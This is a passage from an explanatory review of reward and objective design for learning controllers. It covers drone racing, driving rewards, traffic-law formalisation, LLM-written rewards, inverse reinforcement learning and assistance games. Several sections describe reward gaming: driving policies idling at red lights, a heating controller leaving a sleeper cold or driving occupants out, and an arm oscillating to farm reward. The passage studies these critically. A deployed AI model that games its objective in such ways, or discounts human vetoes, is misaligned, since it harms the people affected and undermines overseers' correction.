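- Contouring control keeps a planned path but drops the timetable. A model predictive controller maximises progress along the path and penalises distance from it.
- Gate progress has no planned path. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise a reward for getting closer to the next gate.

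The gate-progress reward at each step is

r = previous distance to the gate − current distance − 0.01 × rate of rotation

with 10 points for finishing and −10 for a collision.

Song and colleagues call gate progress a task-level objective, but it still gives a reward at every step. Over a whole lap, the distance terms add up to about the same total at any speed, so the incentive to fly fast comes mainly from discounting. Gate progress differs from the other two objectives mainly in that it doesn't prescribe a route.

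The researchers designed all three controllers with a simple model of the drone, then tested them with that model, with a more realistic one and on a real drone. Each entry gives the average lap time and the success rate:

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
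| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Even the tests with the simple model included a delay and random changes in thrust and drag. Trajectory tracking was the fastest method when it worked, but the fastest possible flight uses all the motor power, which leaves little for correcting errors.

This comparison changes both the objective and the method of optimisation, so Song and colleagues also varied them separately. Reinforcement learning tracked the plan less accurately than model predictive control when both minimised the same tracking cost, and both failed with the realistic model. They then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the tracking objective and another on gate progress, without randomising the simulator. With the realistic model, the tracking policy failed, but the gate-progress policy passed every gate. They conclude that reinforcement learning outperformed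 model predictive control because it optimised a better objective, not because it was better at optimising.

The experiments support this conclusion, but the method still matters because classical optimal control can't handle the gate-progress objective. Planned trajectories can work if they leave a safety margin. In earlier work, a tracking controller flew the real drone with a 100% success rate after its designers planned for less thrust than the motors could deliver. Its laps took 6.12 seconds, about 0.8 seconds longer than laps flown with the gate-progress objective. The comparison used a single track, so it tested the controllers on new dynamics but not on new courses.

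### A simple driving reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) asked in *CaRL* whether a driving reward could also leave out instructions on how to drive. They compared their reward with that of Roach, an earlier driving system. Roach's reward adds up terms for how close the car is to the speed, position and orientation that hand-written rules calculate for it at each moment.

These rules create a loophole at traffic lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car keeps earning the full speed reward. Lights in the CARLA simulator often stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to ignore the green light and wait for the next red.

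The CaRL reward at each step is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each p is normally 1 but falls while the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. A serious violation ends the trip, and T is 1 if the car collides or runs a red light and 0 otherwise. The car can't earn more by waiting, since the percentages for a route can't add up to more than 100.

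The researchers trained policies on both rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The result depended on the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps that the algorithm uses for each update. Driving scores run from 0 to 100 and combine route completion with penalties for infractions:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
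| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the policy trained on Roach's reward did not drive on many routes, because it could earn good position and orientation rewards without moving. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth the optimisation, which makes it easier to get stuck in a mediocre solution like this one. With the smaller mini-batch, Roach's more detailed feedback was better.

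Large mini-batches let many simulators collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues used this to train on 300 million steps instead of 10 million, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. Roach with its original settings scored 22, but the 42-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone, because the amount of data and the training settings also changed. When each reward is used with the mini-batch size that works better for it, the difference is only 4 points. The main benefit of the simple reward was that it let them train on more data.

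A system with hand-written rules still scored 73, although it had information about upcoming hazards that a real car would not have. The researchers also trained CaRL on nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. CaRL scored 91.3 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car. In the same two tests, the best earlier planner without hand-written rules, which had learned by imitation, scored 89.6 and 82.7. Each nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner, so the researchers had to add a bonus for surviving each step. Without it, the reward would not have discouraged crashes after the car finished its route.

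The reward also fails the test that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier driving rewards. Ignoring discounting, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the crash penalty T small so that an untrained car isn't punished for starting to drive. A crash therefore loses points mainly because the car can't complete the rest of the route. Compared with a perfect trip, a crash after 10% of the route loses 91 points, but a crash after 95% loses only 6.

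The policies received perfect information about their surroundings, and the benchmarks allowed training in the test towns. Jaeger and colleagues did not test CaRL in new towns, so the results provide little evidence about how well it generalises to unfamiliar places.

### Reference speeds as "principles"

Yang (2026), in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, argues for more guidance on the steps. Yang says a reward compresses the designer's knowledge into a single number, and the agent has to work out that knowledge from a long, noisy series of rewards. Yang's alternative, prescriptive policy learning, scores each action by whether it follows a "principle of behaviour".

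The designer chooses a key quantity q that the actions affect directly, such as a speed, and a reference q̃(s), which is the recommended value of q in state s. An action's score is the expected reduction in the squared distance from the reference:

δ(s, a) = expected value of ½(q̃(s) − q(s))² − ½(q̃(s) − q(s′))²

where s′ is the next state. The method then changes the policy's parameters θ in small steps of size η:

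θ ← θ + η × average of δ(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. The algorithm therefore makes an action more likely if the action moved q closer to the reference, and less likely if it moved q further away. Instead of δ, ordinary policy-gradient learning uses the total reward that follows an action.

In Yang's first task, an agent moves to the right at a constant speed and has to pass through gaps in eight barriers. The principle is to stay as far from the barriers as possible. The key quantity is vertical speed, and the reference is the speed from which gentle braking would stop the agent level with the centre of the next gap:

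reference speed = the smaller of 0.1 and √(0.05 × height difference)

Suppose the agent is 0.08 below the centre and rising at 0.02, with no wind. The reference is then about 0.063 upwards. Thrusting upwards raises the agent's speed to 0.066 and gives a δ of 0.0009, while doing nothing gives −0.0002 and thrusting downwards gives −0.0038. These scores show which action is best before the agent hits or misses a barrier.

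The second task, Lunar Lander, is to land a spacecraft on a pad, and uses references for vertical, horizontal and angular velocity. The third, Reacher, is to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, with a reference speed for each joint. In Lunar Lander without wind, prescriptive policy learning reached a 90% success rate after about 20,000 steps, while PPO needed 520,000. Final success rates were:

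| Task | Prescriptive policy learning | PPO | Soft actor-critic | PPO with δ as its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 100% | 98.8% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Lunar Lander with wind | 84.6% | 81.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reacher | 99.2% | 68.2% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| Reacher with gravity | 99.3% | 14.7% | 37.9% | 0.6% |
| Reacher with gravity and disturbances | 95.2% | 3.1% | 9.8% | 1.9% |

Soft actor-critic is another standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The disturbances were a random payload, random changes in motor strength and noise in the torque.

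The method received much more help than PPO and soft actor-critic did. Yang turned the principle "Stay upright, approach the pad, and avoid descending too fast" into formulas for reference speeds by hand, using gravity, engine strength and a safe touchdown speed of 0.8 m/s. The agent never receives the principle in words. Yang also chose how to weigh the three velocities. For Reacher, the references come from the joint angles that put the tip on the target, so Yang had already solved the geometry that the other algorithms had to learn.

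Another problem with the Reacher comparison is that PPO and soft actor-critic trained on a reward that penalises torque, while Yang counted success only by where the tip ended up. Holding an arm up against gravity takes continuous torque. With gravity and disturbances, prescriptive policy learning had a control energy of 17.7, while the other two stayed below 2. The torque penalty may therefore explain some of their failures, and the gap between 95.2% and 9.8% probably overstates the advantage of prescriptive policy learning.

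The last column of the table tests the title's claim most directly. In these two tasks, PPO almost always failed with δ as its reward, although it succeeded in at least 96% of episodes in the barrier task. Success therefore depends on how the algorithm uses the signal as well as on the signal itself. Prescriptive policy learning judges each action only by its immediate effect, which amounts to treating δ as a reward with a discount factor of zero.

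A likely reason for PPO's failure is that δ does not cancel out as a potential-based bonus does, because the reference changes after every step. An arm that swings back and forth past the target can keep earning reward, since each swing creates a new error to reduce, while an arm that stops at the target earns nothing more. PPO's behaviour in the barrier task fits this explanation. Trained on δ, it thrust on 115 of 116 steps and passed close to the edges of the gaps, while prescriptive policy learning thrust on 86 steps and stayed near the centre.

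Yang also claims that the method generalises better, but reports transfer results only for the method itself. Policies trained without wind landed successfully in 72.5% of episodes with wind, compared with 84.6% for policies trained with it. In Reacher, policies trained with gravity succeeded in 86.2% of episodes after Yang added the disturbances. Without the same figures for PPO and soft actor-critic, readers cannot tell whether their success rates would have fallen further. Policies trained on the standard arm also succeeded in 98.3% of episodes on an arm with coupled joints, but a simple fixed controller that followed the same references succeeded in all of them without training.

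The comparison with that fixed controller is also the best evidence for the method. With gravity and disturbances, the fixed controller succeeded in 59% of episodes at its best setting, compared with 95.2% for prescriptive policy learning. Both used the same references, so learning helped the arm cope with forces that the references ignored. However, the paper is a single-author preprint, and all three tasks are small simulations.

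Yang's results are compatible with the failure of trajectory tracking in drone racing. Song and colleagues' planned trajectory specified where the drone should be at each moment and used all its thrust, so a small error could put the next target out of reach. Yang's references depend on the agent's current state, and those for the lander keep some engine power in reserve. This suggests that guidance on the steps can work under new dynamics if it adapts to the current state and leaves room for correction, but someone still has to design it for each task.

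## How can a principle be written as an objective function?

A caretaker can act on "keep occupants comfortable without waste" straight away, but a controller needs a formula. Getting from one to the other takes roughly six steps:

1. List the cases that the principle has to decide, especially unusual ones.
2. Choose quantities that sensors can measure or a model can estimate.
3. Set a target or limit for each quantity.
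4. Decide how much of one quantity is worth how much of another, and which requirement comes first when two conflict.
5. Look for behaviour that scores well but breaks the principle.
6. Revise the formula, going back to whichever step caused the problem.

A machine can help with the search in step 5, but someone still has to recognise that a high-scoring behaviour breaks the principle.

### Heating an office, step by step

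Suppose the office has a room where an engineer on night duty can sleep. The principle then has to cover at least four cases: a normal working day, an empty building, one person working late, and one person asleep.

The designer chooses three quantities: the indoor temperature T, the heater's power u in kilowatts, and a motion reading m, which is 1 if a sensor has detected movement in the past half hour and 0 otherwise. The target for T is 21 °C. "Waste" has no obvious target, so the designer charges for all energy and uses a weight w to decide how much heating is worthwhile. The cost of one hour is

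m(T − 21)² + wu

With the same heat loss as before and 1 °C outdoors, the steady temperature that minimises the objective while people are moving about is 21 − 0.075w. A designer who would accept 20.7 °C to save energy should set w to 4. Working backwards from an acceptable temperature to the weight is easier than guessing the weight.

The formula works during the working day, when the building is empty, and when someone works late. But when the engineer lies down to sleep, m falls to 0, and the controller gets the best possible score, zero, by turning the heater off. If the building loses 1.5 kWh of stored heat for each degree it cools, the temperature drops from 21 °C to about 10 °C in eight hours.

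A controller that learns from data could also learn to score well by driving people out of the office, because the objective doesn't penalise discomfort once they have left. Holding the office at 20.7 °C loses about 95 points over an eight-hour day. Holding it at 16 °C loses 34 points an hour, but if the staff go home after an hour, the motion reading drops to 0 half an hour later and the controller can turn the heater off. The total loss for the day is then 51 points.

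To protect the sleeper, the designer could add a carbon dioxide sensor in the rest room and count the building as occupied if there has been movement or the gas is above 600 parts per million (ppm). Another option is to fit a model that estimates the probability p that someone is present. Each revision makes the objective harder to read:

| Version | Cost of one hour | What a reader needs to know | Remaining problem |
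|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (T − 21)² | Temperature | Heats an empty building |
| Motion | m(T − 21)² + 4u | Temperature, power and recent movement | Leaves a sleeper cold |
| Motion or carbon dioxide | o(T − 21)² + 4u, where o is 1 if either sensor indicates a person | The same, plus the gas level and why 600 ppm is the limit | Keeps heating until the gas clears |
| Estimated presence | p(T − 21)² + 4u | How the fitted model calculates p | Depends on the model's errors |

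In the last version, the steady temperature that minimises the objective is 21 − 0.3/p, where p is the model's estimate of the probability that someone is there. The office stays at 18 °C if p is 10% and at 15 °C if p is 5%. The formula is still short, but nobody can tell from it what p will be for a person lying still under a blanket.

A simpler correction is to require at least 16 °C at all times. Anyone can understand this rule, and it protects the engineer from the worst of the cold, but it uses 18 kWh for every eight hours the building is empty. None of these changes stops the controller from driving people out. The designer could penalise discomfort throughout working hours, even when nobody is there, but this brings back the waste that the motion sensor was meant to prevent.

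### Sportsmanship in a racing game

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called GT Sophy to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic driving game. They had to translate a principle that people apply case by case into an objective function. Racing rules allow some accidental contact but penalise unsporting collisions, and human stewards decide which is which, partly by considering how the contact affected the cars involved. The agent received information from the game about when two cars touched, but not about who deserved a penalty.

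The researchers first tried to put the stewards' reasoning into the reward by analysing each collision and assigning blame. As they modelled blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive. One possible reason is that any contact the formula blamed on the other car cost the agent nothing. For the final races, the researchers used a cruder rule that penalised every collision, with extra penalties for the kinds that stewards were likely to punish:

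| Penalty | When it applied | Size before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | The agent touched another car, whoever was at fault | 1 |
| Rear-end collision | The agent hit a car in front | Square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | The agent hit a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or collided in a bend without being hit from behind | 1 |

The third penalty applied only at Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks. A larger penalty for all collisions made the agent very timid there, while the more specific third penalty discouraged bad driving without this effect. The researchers also set the weights separately for each track, so they translated the same principle of sportsmanship differently across tracks.

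Other parts of the reward addressed loopholes. An agent rewarded only for progress around the track learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a pass, so the researchers added a bonus for gaining ground on other cars. They also added an equal penalty for losing ground, so the agent couldn't gain reward by dropping back and passing again. To discourage cutting corners, they withheld the progress reward while the agent was off the course.

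The agent's conduct toward other drivers depended on its training opponents as well as on its reward. It became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's built-in drivers, and it stopped being competitive when it trained against aggressive opponents. The same penalties could therefore produce different conduct if the training opponents changed.

People also did part of the judging themselves. A committee reviewed videos and statistics to choose among the trained policies, and test drivers raced against the finalists and reported how they behaved. In October 2021, four GT Sophy cars beat four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52, after losing by 86 to 70 in July. At Sarthe, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, and the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. A single race is too little to compare their sportsmanship, but the agents evidently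 did not win by forcing their opponents off the track.

### Traffic law in temporal logic

Driving on public roads also depends on loosely worded rules, but these are backed by official texts and court decisions. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues point out that traffic rules are rarely as detailed as an engineer would expect. Engineers describe a car's behaviour with positions, speeds and accelerations, while the rules use vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance".

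In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway rules in four stages. They gathered the relevant statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, then rewrote the rules in precise ordinary language. They defined conditions that a computer can check, such as whether two cars share a lane, and combined these into formulas. Lawyers can check the ordinary-language version without knowing any logic. It gives a car a fixed time, for example, which the researchers set at three seconds, to restore a safe gap after another vehicle cuts in. The formulas are either true or false, so a controller can use them as constraints, but it needs a method like the scores of signal temporal logic to tell a near miss from a bad violation.

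*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) splits each rule into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must do. It adds the exceptions to the premise. For instance, the ban on passing on the right doesn't apply in dense traffic or on an acceleration lane.

The hardest words to translate were those that describe an amount without giving a number. The two groups handled some of them as follows:

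| Idea in the rules | Translation | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially higher" speed, required for overtaking | More than 10 km/h faster | Esterle and colleagues |
| Dense traffic | At least eight vehicles within 20 m | Esterle and colleagues |
| Slightly higher speed, allowed when passing slow traffic on the right | Less than 20 km/h faster | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less | Maierhofer and colleagues |
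| Impeding the flow of traffic | At least 54 km/h below the permitted or recommended speed | Maierhofer and colleagues |

The 10 km/h figure comes from a court ruling about lorries, and Esterle and colleagues also applied it to cars because they had no other. They found no official value for dense traffic. Under these translations, a car travelling 15 km/h faster than its neighbour is both slightly and substantially faster. This is consistent because the two phrases belong to different rules, but it shows how much the numbers depend on who chooses them.

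A formula can also hide a choice in one of its parameters. Maierhofer and colleagues define the safe distance to the vehicle ahead as

d = v²/2a − v′²/2a′ + vt

where v is the car's speed, a is its strongest braking and t is its reaction time. v′ and a′ are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. They set a to 10 m/s², a′ to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 108 km/h, the safe distance is then about 11 m. With a reaction time of one second, which Esterle and colleagues assumed, the same formula gives about 32 m. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses formal rules to check a language model's driving decisions, also makes the required distance depend on reaction time. It keeps such rules out of the prompt because the model might interpret them ambiguously.

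Some translations changed what the rule requires. German law tells drivers to move back to the right "as soon as possible" after overtaking. Because this requirement has several exceptions, Esterle and colleagues relaxed it to a ban on moving back before there is a safe gap. A car that never leaves the left lane satisfies the relaxed rule. The separate duty to keep right should prohibit this, but they left the formulas for lane choice for later work.

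Esterle and colleagues also found a conflict between two rules that translation could not settle. Where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let merging cars in one at a time. But on motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, and the regulations do not specify which rule is the exception. They would like a future revision of the law to clarify this. Until it does, an engineer who ranks one rule above the other is making a legal decision.

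Both groups compared their formulas with recordings of real traffic. If almost every driver appears to break a rule, the formula is probably wrong, and Esterle and colleagues say the recordings helped them find errors in their conditions. Less extreme results are harder to interpret. In the data that Maierhofer and colleagues used, only about 37% of more than 2,500 vehicles obeyed every rule tested. About 63% kept a safe distance and 78% obeyed the speed limits. Many drivers may break the law, or the formulas may be stricter than a court would be. For distance, the drivers seem more likely to be at fault, since 11 m at 108 km/h is not a strict requirement. Every vehicle passed the rules on reversing and U-turns, but the recordings contained no such manoeuvres, so they couldn't be used to test whether those formulas detect violations.

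Translations of traffic rules still rarely draw on legal expertise. In a later paper, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff list earlier translations and identify only two that considered court decisions and feedback from lawyers.

### Can language models do the translation?

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had the language model GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions, into the logic programming language Prolog. Their most successful prompt had the model identify who must do what and under which conditions, then describe the scene in words, and then write the logic. Human experts judged 15 of the 20 translations correct. A prompt with 19 worked examples produced 12 correct translations, and the same kind of prompt with rules rewritten in simplified English produced 11. The best method failed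 on two rules that the simplified-English version got right. With only 20 rules, the difference between 15 and 12 correct translations could easily be chance.

*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports a similar accuracy, about 73%, for an earlier system that used GPT-4 to translate traffic rules into temporal logic. More recent language models may do better. A system must also find the right rule before translating it. According to *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driver's obligations depend on the scenario and the jurisdiction, and language models can easily hallucinate when retrieving the provisions that apply.

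For robots, researchers more often ask a language model to write a reward program. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the cycle of writing and revising:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each program that runs.
3. A fitness function, which the researchers supply, scores each policy. For many tasks, it simply records whether the robot succeeded.
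4. GPT-4 receives the best program, together with a record of how each reward term and the fitness score changed during training. It then writes 16 revised programs, and the cycle repeats.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, so GPT-4 wrote 400 programs per task. In one example, the program for turning an object to a target orientation gave a reward of exp(−20 × error). A revision changed 20 to 30, which reduces the reward for an error of 0.05 from 0.37 to 0.22, so earning the same reward requires more precision. Another revision added a penalty for turning too fast.

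The record of individual terms helps because a poor fitness score doesn't show which part of the reward is at fault. Without this record, the average score on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues report that the generated rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, with an average improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, the generated rewards were better than the expert ones or about equal on 24 tasks, which is 83% of 29, so the reported 83% seems to include ties.

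Ma and colleagues found that starting the search from a human-written reward improved the results in every task they tried, even when that reward was poor. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. If so, people should choose the cases and quantities and leave the search for weights to the machine. But the reward program can use only quantities available in code. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) notes that this approach needs a symbolic description of the environment. If the office software has no variable that distinguishes a sleeping person from an empty room, improving the reward program will not add one.

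### Testing outside the loop

Eureka used the same fitness function to select the final rewards and to measure their success. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, which guards against a lucky training run, but the robot, simulator and measure stayed the same. The results show that the loop can find rewards that work well in a known environment, but provide little evidence about new environments. Kaufmann and colleagues' Atari experiments used a more independent measure, the hidden game score.

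*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) includes experiments on tasks other than the original one, using Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In one experiment, the original task is opening a tap, and the unseen tasks are closing a drawer, pressing a button and pressing the button on a coffee machine. In another, the original task is picking up and placing an object, and the unseen tasks include doing so with a wall in the way. These experiments test whether a method carries over to new tasks. An engineer would also want to know whether a finished reward still produces good behaviour when the arm carries a heavier load or a sensor fails, which is a different kind of generalisation.

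Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In *medR* (2026), researchers had several language models write rewards for systems that learn treatment decisions from recorded patient data. The results were consistently suboptimal. For sepsis, a reward written by GPT-5 scored 0.73 on a measure of survival but only 0.50 on one of competence. The paper interprets this as a sign that the system pursued survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. The researchers' own method, which builds the reward from potential functions, had more balanced scores, but they also chose the measures, so the comparison may favour it.

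Other work tries to reduce the human contribution further. *PROF* (2025) generates several reward programs, ranks them and revises the best one automatically. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) also has the language model derive the performance measures from a description of the system and the task. The designer no longer has to write a fitness function, but the reward and its test may then contain the same error. If the model interprets "occupied" as "someone is moving", it can write a reward that leaves out sleeping people and a test that this reward passes.

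### Errors in the code and errors in the reading

A code error means that the program does not calculate what its writer intended. A reading error means that it does, but the writer misunderstood the principle or left part of it out. In Zin and colleagues' experiment, one translation of a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left used "and" instead of "or", which is a clear code error. The motion-sensor formula for the office is a reading error, because it calculates exactly what the designer asked for.

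Some translations leave part of a rule uninterpreted. When a rule mentioned a safe distance, GPT-4.1 often wrote a condition called "safe_distance" without specifying a distance. This is faithful to the law, but a car can't apply it until someone supplies a number.

Ordinary software tests are good at finding code errors, such as a program that fails to run or gives the wrong answer for a simple input. Training a policy can expose further errors, as when Kaufmann and colleagues' simpler reward for Freeway led to a score of zero. But these tests are usually based on the same interpretation of the principle as the program, so adding more of them would not reveal a mistake in that interpretation. For example, the heating program would pass a test that m becomes 0 after half an hour without movement, even though the person in the rest room got cold.

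A test can find a reading error only if it uses a judgement independent of the formula. The stewards and test drivers provided that judgement for GT Sophy. Ma and colleagues tried something similar with a simulated humanoid learning to run. They trained one policy on the best reward that Eureka had found with its fitness function, and another on a reward that GPT-4 had revised in response to a person's written comments. When they showed videos of both to 20 people, a large majority preferred the second policy, which ran slightly slower but had a safer and more stable gait. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not fully match what people want, and further search with the same function would not have revealed the mismatch.

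Testing in new environments can expose a reading error only if the tests include a case where the formula and the principle disagree. For example, an error about sleeping occupants would not show up in offices without a rest room, however many were tested. A night with an engineer asleep in the building would be enough to find it, if someone asked the engineer about the temperature instead of checking the controller's score.

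## Can the objective be learned from people instead of written?

People often find it easier to demonstrate or recognise good behaviour than to define it. The engineer who got cold in the rest room, for example, could have reported the controller's mistake the next morning, even if she couldn't have written a formula to prevent it. A designer can therefore fit the objective to data from people, such as demonstrations of the task or judgements about which of two attempts went better. This saves the designer from choosing the weights, but many objectives may fit the same data and still score behaviour differently in new situations.

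### Demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator picks better options more often, but not always. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula. When actions have certain results, the probability that the demonstrator produces a trajectory τ is

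p(τ) ∝ exp(r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …)

The algorithm adjusts r until the recorded demonstrations are as probable as possible. Suppose a driver has two routes to work and takes the first on 88 days out of 100. Total rewards of 2 for the first route and 0 for the second fit this record, since e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, but totals of 12 and 10 fit it equally well.

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate. Few people could steer a four-legged robot's 12 motors by hand, but most could tell which of two videos shows the better walk. The standard formula for such judgements is the Bradley–Terry model:

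P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

R is the total reward of an attempt. If people prefer attempt A to attempt B in 73% of comparisons, R is about 1 higher for A. Training adjusts the reward function to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Developers of language models use this method widely, and some have another model make the comparisons using written principles.

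### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

A reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration of optimal behaviour. Potential-based bonuses add the same amount to every attempt that starts in the same state, so neither demonstrations nor comparisons of such attempts can show whether the person's reward includes them.

A third kind of ambiguity is more dangerous in new situations. Suppose a caretaker opens valve A every morning to heat the meeting room. This behaviour can be explained by a reward that gives a point for each hour the room is warm, or by one that gives a point for each hour valve A is open. The two rewards agree as long as valve A heats the meeting room. If a plumber swaps the pipes so that valve A heats a storeroom, a controller trained on the second reward will heat the storeroom.

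*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the traditional argument for learning rewards, which is that a reward transfers better than a copied policy because even a slight change in the environment can make the policy unusable. This is true of the caretaker's real reward, but the valve reward depends on the old plumbing as much as a copied policy would. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the problem is general. Under a wide class of assumptions about how people act on their rewards, a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to produce the right policy under another. For many of the same methods, changing only the discount factor also removes the guarantee.

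### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues proposed making the learned reward a function of the state alone. It can then reward a warm meeting room but not an open valve, provided that the valve's position isn't part of the state. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from those of the policy. The classifier's estimate that a step came from the demonstrator is

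D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward the designer wants to keep. The function h has the form of a potential, so it can absorb the bonuses that would otherwise distort g. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy, whose reward at each step is f − log π(a | s). In a new environment, the designer trains a new policy on g.

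Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward that depends only on the state carries over to all dynamics if three conditions hold. The true reward must also depend only on the state, the learned reward must produce the demonstrator's optimal policy in training, and the training dynamics must link all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

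The last condition matters, for example, when a robot on a chequerboard has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, so that it alternates between black and white. A bonus for white squares then adds the same total to every endless path from a given start, so demonstrations can't show whether the bonus belongs in the reward. But a later version of the robot that can stand still may stay on a white square to collect the bonus. If the robot had been able to stand still during training, every square would have been linked and the problem would not have arisen.

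The experiments tested these rewards under changed dynamics. In one, a wall moved so that the route to the goal went around its right side instead of its left. Only the policies trained on state-only rewards from the new method reached the goal consistently. In another, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on the learned state-only reward made the ant turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, while a policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8 and did not move forwards. However, both fell well short of a policy trained on the true reward, which scored 315.5.

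The restriction also excludes some objectives that engineers need. The office controller's energy charge depends on the heater's power, which is an action, so a state-only reward can't include it unless the designer adds recent power use to the state. In a simulated running task with unchanged dynamics, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version 1,839.8. Penalties for effort may explain part of this gap.

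### Showing the task under different dynamics

Demonstrations under more than one set of dynamics can also reduce the ambiguity. If the caretaker switches to valve B after the plumber's visit, the reward for opening valve A no longer fits the caretaker's behaviour. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) reviews earlier proofs that two demonstrators with the same reward can reveal it up to a constant, if their dynamics differ in a particular way. But those proofs assume perfect knowledge of the demonstrators' policies.

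With a finite number of demonstrations, the training environments' dynamics may differ but not by enough to identify the true reward. In an example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the demonstrator prefers one of two states, but in both training environments actions barely affect which state comes next. The demonstrator therefore acts almost at random, and a reward with its sign reversed explains the behaviour nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward heads for the wrong state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much the dynamics differ. They prove that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics are enough for approximate transfer to any dynamics, and that demonstrations under one set are enough when the dynamics change only slightly.

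Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the machine choose the dynamics under which it requests each demonstration. It tries every available set of dynamics once, then picks the set that should reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least. After n rounds, the worst-case loss across the available dynamics falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the number of sets. For dynamics outside this collection, some error can remain even with more demonstrations. The researchers report that their method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

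These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so someone still has to decide what to measure, as with a written objective.

### Assistance games

The methods described so far usually produce one reward, which the machine then treats as correct. Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the machine should instead stay uncertain about what people want and keep learning from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues formalised this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game, now called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward that depends on a parameter θ. The person knows θ, but the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

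Russell argues that a machine that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Suppose the office controller wants to turn off the heating at night. It estimates a 90% chance that the building is empty, which would make the plan worth 2 points, and a 10% chance that someone is asleep there, which would make it worth −10 points. The expected value of acting alone is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. If a person who always decides correctly can veto the plan first, the expected value rises to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A controller that treated its objective as certain would calculate no benefit from the veto.

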